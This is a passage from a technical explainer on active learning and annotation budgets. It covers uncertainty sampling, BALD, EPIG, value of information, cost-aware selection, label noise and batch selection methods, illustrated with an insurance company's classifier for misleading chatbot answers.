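# How to allocate scarce human annotation: choosing examples, annotators and the form of labels under cost limits

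## The labelling problem: what is bought, at what cost and for what purpose

Annotation is the work of attaching human judgments to data, either to train a computer system or to check how well it performs. For example, a person might mark an email as spam, correct a transcript, or decide which of two chatbot answers is better. Raw data are usually plentiful, but judging them takes people's time, so only a small share is ever labelled. Much of the research on choosing that share is called active learning, in which the model being trained, or a rule based on it, chooses which examples people label. Active learning has roots in optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with which measurements to take when each one is expensive. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) brought the scattered early work together.

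Suppose an insurance company runs an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about their policies. The company has stored 200,000 answers, some of them misleading. It wants to train a classifier to flag misleading answers, and it also wants to know how often the assistant gives them. It has 400 hours of reviewers' time. At four minutes an answer, that allows 6,000 judgments, or 3% of the stored answers.

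The 200,000 unlabelled answers are called the pool, and the 400 hours are called the budget. A budget can also be a sum of money or a number of labels. Each reviewer is an annotator, and each judgment is a label, whatever form it takes. An acquisition function is the formula that scores every unlabelled example by how useful its label is likely to be.

### One round of active learning

Reviewers first label 200 answers picked at random, and the company trains its classifier on those labels. The classifier then gives each of the other 199,800 answers a probability p of being misleading, and the acquisition function turns p into a score. One of the simplest acquisition functions, uncertainty sampling, favours the answers on which the classifier is least sure. It could use the score 1 − |2p − 1|, which is highest when p is one half. An answer with p = 0.97 then scores 0.06, one with p = 0.08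 scores 0.16, and one with p = 0.52 scores 0.96. The reviewers label the 100 highest-scoring answers, and the company adds these labels to the training set and retrains the classifier. All the scores then change, because the retrained classifier may give a p near 0 or 1 to answers that previously had a p near one half. The cycle repeats until the reviewers' hours run out, which at this pace takes 58 rounds.

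Settles illustrates the possible gain with 400 artificial points in two overlapping clusters. A simple classifier trained on 30 random points classified 70% of the rest correctly. When the 30 points were chosen by uncertainty sampling, which picked mostly points near the border between the clusters, accuracy rose to 90%. In a test on real text, the classifier had to tell posts about baseball from posts about hockey. After 30 labels, its accuracy was 81% with selected examples and 73% with random ones. The standard way to judge a selection method is to compare it with a random baseline, which uses the same number of randomly chosen examples. Both tests are easy problems with two classes and a small model, and Settles adds that publication bias may make active learning as a whole look more successful than it is.

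The loop can also run without a pool. In a stream, examples arrive one at a time and the system decides immediately whether to request a label for each. Some early learners created their own examples. Baum and Lang tried this in 1992 with handwritten characters, but many of the images their network generated were hybrids with no recognisable symbol, so human annotators could not label them sensibly. A pool of real cases avoids that problem.

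### Which example, which annotator, which form of label

The loop determines only which answers people review. The company must also decide whether to use a lawyer, a customer-service worker, or three customer-service workers whose verdicts it combines (a separate literature covers methods for making this choice). It must also decide whether to ask reviewers for a yes-or-no verdict, a score from one to ten, a choice between two answers to the same question, or a rewritten answer. All these choices draw on the same limited hours. If a rewrite takes forty minutes, a reviewer could have given ten verdicts in that time.

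Much of the training of chatbots relies on preference comparisons, in which people choose between two answers. Writing an ideal answer is slow, and qualities such as tone have no single correct version. People often find it much easier to say which of two answers they prefer (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers collect many such comparisons and fit a reward model to them, often a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, the reward r. They then train another model to write answers that earn a high reward. A penalty keeps the new model close to its starting point, because the reward model is imperfect and hard training against it tends to exploit its errors.

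The usual link between rewards and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For answers a and b to the same prompt,

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b))).

If r_a is 1.5 and r_b is 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so annotators should prefer a about 73 times in 100. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For the pair with a difference of 1, if the annotator picks a, as expected, the gradient widens the gap and has size 0.27. If the annotator picks b, the gradient narrows the gap and has size 0.73, so the surprising label moves the model almost three times as hard as the expected one.

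The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 0.73, so the two cases can't be distinguished by collecting more comparisons. This matters for the insurance company because a model can learn from comparisons which of two answers is better, but not whether the better one is fit to send to a customer.

### Training a model and measuring one

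The company needs labels for training and for measurement, and the two purposes call for different ones. A training label is worth having if it improves the classifier, so borderline cases are good candidates, while the thousandth obvious case adds almost nothing. The answers labelled for measurement have to be representative of all the others.

If 5% of the stored answers are misleading and reviewers judge 600 random answers, which takes 40 of the 400 hours, the standard error of the estimated rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 600), or about 0.9 percentage points. The estimate will fall within 1.7 points of the true rate about 95% of the time. If the company tried to save those hours by reusing the answers that uncertainty sampling picked for training, perhaps 40% of these borderline answers would be misleading, and a manager who took that figure for the overall rate would be wrong by a factor of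 eight. The company can correct this bias by weighting each label if it selected answers at random with unequal but known chances, but not if it simply took the top of a ranking. Unlike a random sample, a chosen training set is also tied to the model used to choose it and, as Settles describes, may work less well for a later model of a different kind.

Annotator mistakes also affect measurement and training differently. If 5% of answers are misleading and reviewers catch all of them but wrongly flag 3% of the sound ones, the measured rate is 7.9%. More labels of the same quality make the estimate more precise but don't correct this error. A classifier can often work well despite scattered errors like these in its training set, which is a reason to assign the more careful reviewers to measurement.

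Measuring and training also need different numbers of labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) simulates a typical measuring job, comparing hate speech on Twitter and YouTube with that on Reddit. The analyst starts with model-made labels for 2,974 comments and sees human judgments for only 300 of them. A few hundred labels may not help training, and may even harm it. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open language model, on human comparisons of summaries, and had an AI judge compare the model's summaries with reference ones. The judge preferred the model's summaries 41% of the time before training and 28% after training on 769 comparisons. The figure returned to its starting level only at about 6,000 comparisons. For measuring, 769 randomly sampled judgments are enough to estimate any such percentage to within about 3.5 points. The number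 of labels needed for training varies enormously with the task (30 were useful for baseball and hockey), so the company cannot assume that a number that suits one purpose will suit the other.

### What a label costs

Pay is the easiest cost to see. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, non-experts recruited through the platform Prolific at £9 an hour labelled 5,000 comments for $416, about 8 cents each. Experts are paid far more. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, recruiters for AI companies were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys in October 2026, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. These are advertised rates, and the highest are well above the $86 an hour that Mercor, a platform that places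 experts with AI companies, gives as its own average (Fortune, 2026). Rates also vary by platform. In *The AI Training Rate Card*, the job board AITraining.jobs's tally for 4 December 2026, median rates for legal, medical and financial work open to US residents ranged from $24 on one platform to $300 on another. The insurance company's 400 hours would cost about $4,800 at the Prolific rate, $34,400 at Mercor's average and $160,000 at the top attorney's rate.

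The time each label takes varies as much as pay. The fewer than 20 trained annotators behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, took from 10 seconds to 5 minutes per comparison, at a cost of $0.10 to $0.70. Because time can vary thirtyfold, the number of labels is a poor measure of cost. A selection method that halves the number of labels saves nothing if the examples it picks take twice as long to judge, and borderline cases may well take longer. Some tasks take far more time. Annotators for *ProfBench* (2025), a test of professional knowledge, spent 10 to 20 hours on each one. At Mercor's average rate, that would be $860 to $1,720 per task, excluding the wages of the reviewers who approved each stage.

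Labelling also takes time. The Skywork team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week and took roughly nine months. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), crowdworkers finished each study within two days, while students working for course credit took several weeks. Delays slow active learning more than random sampling, because each round has to wait for the previous round's labels. If each of the insurance company's 58 rounds took two days, the process would take almost four months, whereas a random sample could go to the reviewers all at once.

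Annotators also need training and screening before their labels are useful. Candidates for *Xpertbench* (2026), another test of expert skills, sat an examination in their field and then did a trial annotation, and the organisers dropped those who fell short. When screening comes after the work, the buyer pays for some labels and then discards them. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports this expense in unusual detail for a small task, deciding whether "they" in a sentence means one person or several. Crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers kept only some of their answers, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students were cheaper, at $68.75. Measured per 100 correct answers, the crowdworkers were cheaper, at $59.82 against $85.13. The crowdworkers' figure can only be that low if it includes correct answers from people whose work the researchers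 discarded, so the price per usable example is the better guide for a buyer.

Selection takes computation. Uncertainty sampling needs one prediction for each example in the pool. More elaborate acquisition functions require retraining the model with each possible label for each example to estimate how far its errors would fall. According to Settles, choosing one query this way for a simple two-class model takes computation proportional to U × L × G, where U is the size of the pool, L the number of labels so far and G the number of gradient steps in retraining. In the insurance company's first round, U × L alone is about 40 million. Researchers have therefore scored only a subsample of the pool or approximated the retraining.

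Annotators tire, so the hours in a 400-hour budget are not all equally good. For *MRMR* (2025), a test of searching through text and images, annotators needed about ten minutes a question. The organisers recommended no more than ten questions a day, or under two hours of judging, to keep the workload manageable. A second person's check added four minutes to each question.

### Four assumptions about the annotator

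Most of these costs are missing from the classic version of active learning, in which the learner sends a question to an "oracle" and gets the answer back. *Proactive learning* (Donmez and Carbonell, 2008) rejects four assumptions behind this version: there is only one annotator, the annotator is always right, the annotator always answers, and every label costs the same.

The insurance company could not rely on any of these four assumptions. It can choose between lawyers and customer-service staff, whose wages differ greatly. Its reviewers will sometimes be busy, or will decline to judge a clause they do not understand. Some answers take seconds to check, while others require reading the whole policy. The company also cannot assume that every label is right. In the summarisation study by Banerjee and colleagues, two of the researchers judged the same 50 pairs of summaries under the same instructions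 and agreed on 60% of them, when chance agreement would be about 50%. On general helpfulness they agreed on 80%. When two people disagree about a pair, either one of them is wrong or the pair has no single right label, and an acquisition function that assumes an infallible oracle allows for neither possibility.

Donmez and Carbonell's method chooses both which example to label next and which annotator to send it to, aiming to gain the most within a fixed budget. On several data sets, it did better in most cases than relying on any one imperfect annotator.

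## Informative examples: the uncertainty a label can remove

Another label helps when a model's prediction is uncertain because the model has been trained on too few labels, but no number of labels will remove uncertainty that arises because people would split evenly on the example. Uncertainty sampling does not distinguish these cases, because it assumes that a model learns most from the examples with the least certain predictions. Better acquisition functions do distinguish them, and can also account for whether the information gained is relevant to the task and how much the label costs.

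### Scores from one model's probabilities

Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, named uncertainty sampling and tested it on a pool of 319,463 news headlines. They wanted classifiers for ten rare topics, such as Burma and bonds, each of which covered between 0.07% and 0.5% of the headlines. Random sampling works badly on topics this rare, because 500 random labels will usually include no examples of a topic that covers one text in 1,000. Lewis and Gale started each classifier with three headlines on its topic, then ran 249 rounds, each time labeling the four headlines the classifier was least sure about. This cut the number of labels needed for a given level of effectiveness by a factor of up to 500, though selection helps most when topics are very rare.

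With two classes, the usual measures of uncertainty all rank examples in the same order. With three or more classes they can disagree. Write p(y|x) for the model's probability that example x has label y, and let y₁ and y₂ be the most probable and second most probable labels. The three common scores are

least confidence = 1 − p(y₁|x), where the highest score wins;

margin = p(y₁|x) − p(y₂|x), where the lowest score wins;

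entropy = H[y|x] = −Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x), where the highest score wins.

Suppose the insurance company's reviewers can mark an answer as sound, misleading or unclear, and the classifier gives three answers these probabilities:

| Answer | Sound | Misleading | Unclear | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | **0.01** | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.14 | **0.54** | 0.06 | 1.44 |
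| 3 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.22 | **1.52** |

The least-confidence score uses only the highest predicted probability, and the margin score uses only the highest two. Entropy uses the whole distribution, but it also includes uncertainty between unlikely labels that would not change the prediction.

Experiments have not settled which score is best. In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) describe three earlier comparisons that all found uncertainty-based methods best, though each recommended a different one. Two others favoured methods not based on uncertainty, and some found that no method consistently beat random sampling across datasets. Gonsior and colleagues suspect that differences in set-up, such as the datasets and the type of model, explain much of the conflict.

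All three scores also share a limitation. They use a single set of probabilities, which contains no information about why the model is unsure.

### Two answers with the same entropy

Suppose two hypotheses about the insurance company's assistant are equally likely. The first is that its answers about flood damage are mostly misleading, and the second is that they are mostly sound. Answer A is unrelated to floods and so vaguely worded that a reviewer has a 50% chance of calling it misleading under either hypothesis. Answer B is about flood damage, and its chance of being misleading is 90% under the first hypothesis and 10% under the second. Averaged over the hypotheses, the probability is 50% for both answers, so both have an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no label, and uncertainty sampling ranks them equally.

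Labelling A leaves the two hypotheses as likely as before, so it provides no information about them. If a reviewer calls B misleading, however, the probability that flood answers are mostly misleading rises from 50% to 90% by Bayes' rule. If the reviewer calls B sound, the probability falls to 10%. Either way, the uncertainty about the hypotheses drops from 1 bit to about 0.47, so labelling B provides about 0.53 bit of information.

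A's uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from noise or ambiguity in the labels themselves. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more labels can remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster, who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may offer 20% as a best estimate from too little data. Most examples have some of each kind. Even if the company knew which hypothesis was true, 0.47 bit of doubt about B's label would remain.

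The quantity that separates A from B is the expected information gain about the model's parameters. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, called their method for computing it BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. If θ stands for the parameters (here, the two hypotheses) and D for the labels collected so far, then

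BALD(x) = H[θ|D] − E_y H[θ|D, x, y] = H[y|x, D] − E_θ H[y|x, θ].

The first version is the calculation just done for B, the uncertainty about θ now minus the average uncertainty after the label arrives. It requires updating the model once for each possible label of each candidate, or about 400,000 times in the insurance company's first round. The second version gives the same number, because y carries as much information about θ as θ carries about y, but it requires only predictions. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, which is 1 − 0.47 for B and 1 − 1 for A.

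The subtraction matters only if some examples are noisier than others, because when the noise is the same everywhere, the second term is constant and entropy and BALD produce the same ranking. If the noise varies, selection by entropy can repeatedly choose examples from regions where the labels are close to random, as Houlsby and colleagues point out.

An older method, query by committee, leads to almost the same measure as BALD. In the original version, by Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, the learner draws two classifiers at random from all those that fit the labels so far and requests a label wherever the two disagree. Lewis and Gale note that this assumes noise-free labels and a perfect classifier somewhere in the set. Later versions train a committee of C models and measure how their votes split. If V(y) members choose label y, the vote entropy is −Σ (V(y)/C) log₂ (V(y)/C). Vote entropy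 doesn't account for how confident the members are. If three of five members give one class a probability of 0.51 and two give it 0.49, the vote entropy is 0.97 bit, although the members practically agree and labeling the example would provide less than 0.0003 bit of information. A better measure is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of each member's probabilities from the committee's mean. If the members represent equally likely hypotheses, this is algebraically identical to BALD.

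Finding the best set of examples is computationally intractable, so in practice learners pick greedily. BALD scores each example separately, so the hundred highest-scoring examples in a batch may all be near-copies of B. Houlsby and colleagues also apply the formula to preference comparisons by treating each pair as a single example.

### Getting disagreement out of a neural network

BALD needs several plausible sets of predictions, but an ordinary neural network provides only one. The most direct remedy is to train an ensemble of networks from different random starting points and treat each as a hypothesis, but each additional network requires more computation. Dropout requires less because it uses a single network. Many networks are already trained with dropout, which switches off a random fraction of their units at each step. If units continue to switch off at random during prediction,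 the same network gives slightly different probabilities on each pass, and the passes can serve as a committee. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) used 100 such passes per example in some experiments. In others, they treated each decision tree in a random forest as a hypothesis.

Ian Osband and colleagues introduced epistemic neural networks, which put ensembles and dropout into one framework. Such a network takes an example x and a random number or vector z as input, and each value of z gives one hypothesis. In an ensemble, z selects a member, and with dropout it selects which units are off. The epinet, a design that needs less computation, attaches a small network to a large one. The small network takes z and the large network's internal features as input and adds a correction to the large network's output. Training fits the outputs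 to the labels for every value of z, so the spread across values of z should shrink where labels are plentiful and persist where they are scarce.

Such a network can predict several labels jointly, and these joint predictions distinguish A from B. Two answers like A would receive the same label 50% of the time, whereas two answers like B would receive the same label 82% of the time, because the same unknown fact about flood answers affects both labels.

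The spread is only an estimate, though, and it can fail without warning. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) fitted five adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, to one language model, Qwen3-8B, and used them as an ensemble to guide a search for new solutions to mathematical problems. In pilot runs, the adapters all trained on the same material and became nearly identical within two or three passes, and their measured disagreement fell below 0.001. In active learning, a collapse like this would make every example in the pool look uninformative. Riaz and colleagues prevented it with a penalty that pushes the adapters to respond to different features of the input, which kept disagreement three to four orders of magnitude higher. This doesn't show that the disagreement measures uncertainty accurately, since some of the increase may come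 from the penalty itself.

### Outliers and irrelevant examples

Even when estimated perfectly, BALD can favour useless labels, because it counts all information about the parameters equally. In an extreme case given by Bickford Smith and colleagues, a model learns a curve, but the user cares only about its height between 0 and 1. The learner takes M measurements, at the points M, 2M and so on up to M². As M grows, the information about the whole curve increases without limit, while information about the stretch between 0 and 1 falls to zero.

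In practice the distant points are outliers. The insurance company's pool might contain garbled test messages, or answers about a policy the company stopped selling years ago. Nobody has labelled anything like them, so the hypotheses predict different labels for them and BALD scores them highly.

The remedy Bickford Smith and colleagues propose is the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. It measures how much a candidate's label y is expected to reveal about the label y* of a target example x*, drawn at random from the cases the model will have to judge:

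EPIG(x) = E_x* E_y ( H[y*|x*] − H[y*|x*, x, y] ).

B's label reveals 0.32 bit about a target that is another flood answer like B, and nothing about a target unrelated to floods. So if 5% of future answers are like B and the rest are unrelated to floods, B's EPIG is 0.016 bit, although its BALD score is still 0.53. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea behind EPIG to a measure that David MacKay published in 1992.

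In an experiment on an artificial two-class problem, with a pool of 100,000 points and a budget of 50 labels, BALD did far worse than the random baseline, while EPIG performed well. Enlarging the pool made BALD worse, because a larger pool contains more unusual points. In another test, the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained images of all ten digits in equal numbers, and annotators would mark the other eight "neither". EPIG beat BALD by a wide margin, and by a smaller one when the pool had no irrelevant digits. EPIG also performed well when the researchers used the pool itself as a stand-in for the target cases.

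An unusual example can be informative about common ones, so filtering out the strange examples first, though simpler, could lose useful information. For example, an answer about a flooded houseboat might show how the assistant interprets the flood clause in every home policy.

EPIG requires a sample of target cases, and for classification it takes more computation than BALD because it compares each candidate with many targets. *When, Where, How* (2026) adapts EPIG to tabular foundation models, which take labelled rows of a table as input and predict labels for new rows without retraining. The method adds a candidate to the input with each possible label in turn and measures how much the predictions for the target rows change. It needs no committee, and the score is zero exactly when no possible label would change those predictions.

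### What a label is worth to a decision

A smaller entropy is not always worth paying for. If the company is collecting labels in order to decide something, it can measure each label by the loss it would avoid. Let a be an action, z the unknown fact and ℓ(a, z) the loss from taking a when z is true. The expected value of information is

VOI(x) = min_a E[ℓ(a, z)] − E_y ( min_a E[ℓ(a, z) | x, y] ),

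the expected loss of the best action now, minus the expected loss of the best action once the label is known.

Suppose the company must decide whether to switch off its assistant's flood answers, and either mistake would cost $10,000. At present either choice has an expected loss of $5,000. After a label for B, the company would be 90% sure which choice was right, and the expected loss would fall to $1,000, so the label is worth $4,000. Now suppose that leaving misleading answers online would cost $100,000 and switching off sound ones only $5,000. The company should switch the flood answers off now, at an expected loss of $2,500. Even if a reviewer called B sound, a 10% chance of losing $100,000 would outweigh a 90% chance of losing $5,000. The label would still remove 0.53 bit of uncertainty, but its value is zero because it can't change the decision.

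*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) shows that this formula includes the others as special cases. The expected loss of the best available action measures uncertainty. It equals the variance under squared error and the entropy under logarithmic loss. With logarithmic loss, the formula gives BALD if z is the parameters and EPIG if z is a target example and its label.

Value of information has two practical weaknesses. People often can't state the loss in advance, which is one reason Houlsby and colleagues prefer to measure information. Valuing labels one at a time can also end the search too early. In the $100,000 case, a single label like B is worth nothing. But if two such labels both came back "sound", the probability that flood answers were mostly misleading would fall to about 1%, and the company would leave those answers online. The pair is worth about $1,500 before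 the company pays for either label, but a rule that looks only one label ahead would never buy the first.

### Gain per minute

Answer C is short and mentions flooding only in passing. Its chance of being misleading is 70% under one hypothesis and 30% under the other, so its label provides about 0.12 bit of information, compared with 0.53 for B. But a reviewer can judge C in half a minute, while B takes four minutes because the reviewer has to read the flood clause. Labeling C yields 0.24 bit a minute and labeling B yields 0.13, so C should come first.

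Donmez and Carbonell were one of three groups that independently proposed this kind of ranking in 2008. It is attractive because it works even when gain and cost have different units, such as bits and minutes, and so cannot be subtracted. Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2015), in *An Analytic and Empirical Evaluation of Return-on-Investment-Based Active Learning*, worked out when the ranking is optimal, meaning that it gives the greatest average benefit over the whole range of spending. They list four conditions: benefit and cost are uncorrelated; neither depends on the order in which people label the examples; each label is independent of the others, given its example and the labels already collected; and the estimates of benefit and cost are correct up to a constant factor.

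The condition about order fails in almost any real pool, including this one. An annotator could label eight answers like C in the four minutes B takes. At about 0.12 bit each, they would gain 0.95 bit if the gains simply added up. But all eight bear on the same question, so each adds less than the one before, and together they gain only 0.60 bit, which is still more than B's 0.53. If each took 40 seconds, C would still gain more per minute than B, at 0.18 bit, but only six such answers would fit into four minutes, and together they would gain 0.50 bit. A company with exactly four minutes of annotation time should then label B.

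Haertel and colleagues tested the method by simulating 20 annotators who each spent 50 hours marking parts of speech in newspaper sentences. Benefit and cost were only weakly correlated, and hardly at all later in training. When the learner used each sentence's true cost, every benefit score beat the random baseline, even a constant score, which means labelling the lowest-cost sentences first. When the learner had to estimate costs, the constant score did much worse than random and least confidence did no better than random.

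Least confidence scores a sentence as 1 − p, where p is the probability of its best tagging. These scores are nearly all alike, because a long sentence has so many possible taggings that even the best one has a tiny probability. Suppose the best tagging of one sentence has probability 0.001 and takes a minute to check, and that of another has probability 0.0001 and takes 1.2 minutes. Least confidence scores them 0.9990 and 0.9999, so after division by checking time the quicker sentence ranks higher, at 1.00 against 0.83. Scoring by −log₂ p ranks sentences in the same order as least confidence before division, but it gives these two 10.0 and 13.3, so after division the slower sentence ranks higher, at 11.1 against 10.0.

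Haertel and colleagues use this to explain why Settles, Craven and Friedland, who used a different score with too little spread, had earlier found no gain from dividing by cost on similar tasks. The evidence comes from a single task, and the learner's cost formula had the same form as the one that generated the simulated times, an advantage a real project would not have.

### Wrong labels

The figures for A, B and C assume that every reviewer's verdict is correct. If reviewers instead give the wrong verdict 20% of the time, at random, B's probabilities of being marked misleading become 74% and 26%, and the gain from labelling it falls from 0.53 bit to 0.17. Unless a model includes this error rate, it will overestimate the gain and update too strongly on the label. After one wrong label for B, it would give 90% probability to the wrong hypothesis. It would also estimate the gain from labelling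 another flood answer at only 0.21 bit, so selection would move away from the examples most likely to expose the mistake.

No acquisition function seems to be immune to label noise. Gonsior and colleagues cite a study which found that noise significantly affected performance and that no method resisted it better than the others. They suggest clearer guidelines or several annotators instead. Some noise is tolerable, however. Lewis and Gale took their labels from newswire keywords, so their "bonds" category included an obituary of the ornithologist James Bond.

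### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

The distinction between A and B is clear because one of the two hypotheses is true by construction and the model updates exactly by Bayes' rule. Real models meet neither condition, and researchers disagree about how much of the distinction still applies to them.

*JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, which is supposed to be irreducible. For example, reviewers who disagree about answer A might agree if they could see the customer's question. Labels cannot always remove epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) divides it into uncertainty about which type of model is right and uncertainty about how well the fitted model approximates the best one of its type. More labels reduce the second kind, but they cannot make a classifier that only counts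 words take word order into account.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* goes further and calls the scheme incoherent. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for three quantities that need not be equal: the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the evaluation data, and the average entropy in BALD's second term. BALD only estimates how far the model's uncertainty would fall with unlimited data, though many papers treat it as a measurement of epistemic uncertainty. In simple models where the true value could be calculated, that estimate was often badly wrong when there were few labels, because a model that has seen little data simulates future labels poorly.

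In the paper's active-learning experiments, BALD chose better training examples than plain entropy, even though entropy was the better estimate of that long-run fall. The proposed explanation is that BALD tracks how much the next label will reveal about the parameters, which is a more immediate effect. The paper does not present this as a general law. It recommends replacing the two kinds of uncertainty with an estimate of how much a finite number of new labels would reduce the expected loss, given a specified loss, learning method and way of gathering data.

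The criticism has limited importance for choosing labels, because the insurance company needs only a rough ranking of its 199,800 unlabelled answers to decide which to judge next. The criticism matters much more if the company uses the same scores to decide when to stop labelling. A low BALD score can mean that only ambiguity remains, but it can also mean that the ensemble has collapsed or that every hypothesis under consideration is wrong in the same way.

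## Representative examples: coverage, small budgets and batches

Suppose forty customers asked the insurance company's assistant about flooded basements and received almost the same answer. The classifier gives each answer a probability of being misleading between 0.49 and 0.51. Its next most uncertain predictions are 0.47 for an answer about a stolen bicycle and 0.54 for one about hail. Uncertainty sampling would fill a batch of ten with basement answers, although labeling one would reveal the right label for most of the other nine. Retraining after every label would avoid this waste, but retraining a neural network that often takes too long, so learners select examples in batches.

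A batch is diverse if its members differ from one another, and representative if they resemble the pool as a whole. Diversity alone is not enough, since ten garbled test messages could all be different, and labeling them would still teach us nothing about ordinary answers.

### Scoring the batch as a whole

One remedy is to measure the information in all the labels together. A label for answer B, the flood answer from the previous section, provides 0.53 bit. Ten answers like B therefore have BALD scores that add up to 5.3 bits, but they all bear on the same yes-or-no question, which had only 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with. Ten answers about ten unrelated questions could really provide 5.3 bits. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, replaced the sum with the joint information gain:

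BatchBALD(x₁, …, x_b) = H[y₁, …, y_b | D] − E_θ H[y₁, …, y_b | θ].

The algorithm starts with the example that has the highest BALD score, then repeatedly adds whichever example raises the joint score most. Once B is in the batch, a second answer like it would add only 0.21 bit, so the algorithm first adds an answer on an unrelated topic that provides 0.3 bit. This greedy procedure always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible batch's score.

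To test BatchBALD, Kirsch and colleagues made three slightly noisy copies of every image in a set of handwritten digits. With batches of ten, BALD did worse than random selection, while BatchBALD still performed well. On the original images, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy and BALD needed 250. However, BatchBALD takes a lot of computation. A batch of 100 yes-or-no labels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes, so the algorithm has to estimate the joint entropy from a sample of them. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) presents an approximation for large batches that takes less computation.

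### Typical examples and covered ground

Other methods ignore the classifier's predictions and use only the distribution of examples in the pool. They represent each example by an embedding, a list of numbers that a pretrained model computes so that similar examples lie close together.

TypiClust, from Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, looks for examples in crowded regions. It measures how typical an example is by the inverse of its average distance to its K nearest neighbours (K is usually 20):

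Typicality(x) = 1 / ( (1/K) Σ ‖x − x_i‖ ).

The most typical examples in a pool tend to resemble one another, so TypiClust also divides the pool into clusters. If the company has 100 labelled answers and wants to label 100 more, TypiClust forms 200 clusters. At least 100 of them will contain no labelled answers. TypiClust then picks the most typical answer from each of the 100 largest unlabelled clusters. In tests on images, Hacohen and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they picked a random member of each cluster instead, and also when they picked typical examples without clustering.

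ProbCover states its aim more directly. Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, draw a ball of radius δ around each labelled example and choose the set of examples whose balls together cover the largest share of the pool. The reasoning starts from a classifier that gives every example the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Call a ball pure if everything inside it has the same label as its centre. Then

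error ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity),

where purity is the share of examples whose balls are pure. If 100 answers cover 60% of the pool at a radius with 95% purity, the error is at most 45%. A larger radius might raise coverage to 90% but cut purity to 50%, and the limit would then rise to 60%.

Like BatchBALD, ProbCover works greedily. It links each example to all those within distance δ, picks the one with the most links to uncovered examples, marks those as covered and repeats. To choose δ without labels, it sorts the pool into as many clusters as there are classes, uses these in place of true labels, and takes the largest δ at which 95% of examples are linked only to others in their own cluster. This could go wrong for the insurance company, because two clusters of its answers might correspond to home and car policies rather than to sound and misleading answers. *Generalized Coverage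 for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning* (Bae, Noh and Sutherland, 2024) made the choice of δ less critical by letting coverage fade gradually with distance.

An earlier method, core-set selection, insists on covering everything. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, choose the set S that minimises the distance from the worst-covered example to its nearest labelled one:

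min_S max_x min_{s∈S} d(x, s).

With a small budget, this rule tends to select unusual examples, because a single outlier can determine the maximum distance. When Yehuda and colleagues picked 5 of 600 artificial points, core-set chose only outliers, while ProbCover chose points from dense regions.

### Uncertain and varied at once

*Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (Ash, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents BADGE, a method that combines uncertainty with diversity. For each example, BADGE treats the classifier's own prediction as the true label and calculates the gradient, a vector that describes how training on that label would change the network's last layer. With two classes, the gradient's length is √2(1 − p)‖z‖, where p is the probability of the predicted label and z is the network's internal features of the example. For the same ‖z‖, the gradient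 is therefore 16 times as long for a prediction made with probability 0.52 as for one made with 0.97.

BADGE then draws examples one at a time, with probability proportional to the squared distance between an example's vector and the nearest vector already drawn. Near-copies have almost the same vector, so once one is in the batch, the others are unlikely to be drawn. Examples that the model predicts confidently have short vectors, which are close together because they all lie near zero, so BADGE seldom draws many of them. The procedure is a fast substitute for drawing whole batches with probability proportional to the squared volume that their vectors span. This volume is large when the vectors are long and point in different directions.

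*Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) describes a more recent algorithm that guarantees a batch with at least half the value of the best possible one, counting both usefulness and spread. GIST sets a minimum distance between chosen examples and greedily takes the most valuable ones that respect it. It repeats this for many distances and keeps the best batch. Guaranteeing more than 56% of the optimum is computationally intractable in general.

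### Small budgets and large ones

Hacohen and colleagues argued in 2022 that small and large budgets call for opposite strategies. In their model, a share p of the examples lies in an easy region and the rest in a hard one, and the learner masters each region separately. With m₁ labels in the easy region and m₂ in the hard one, the total error is

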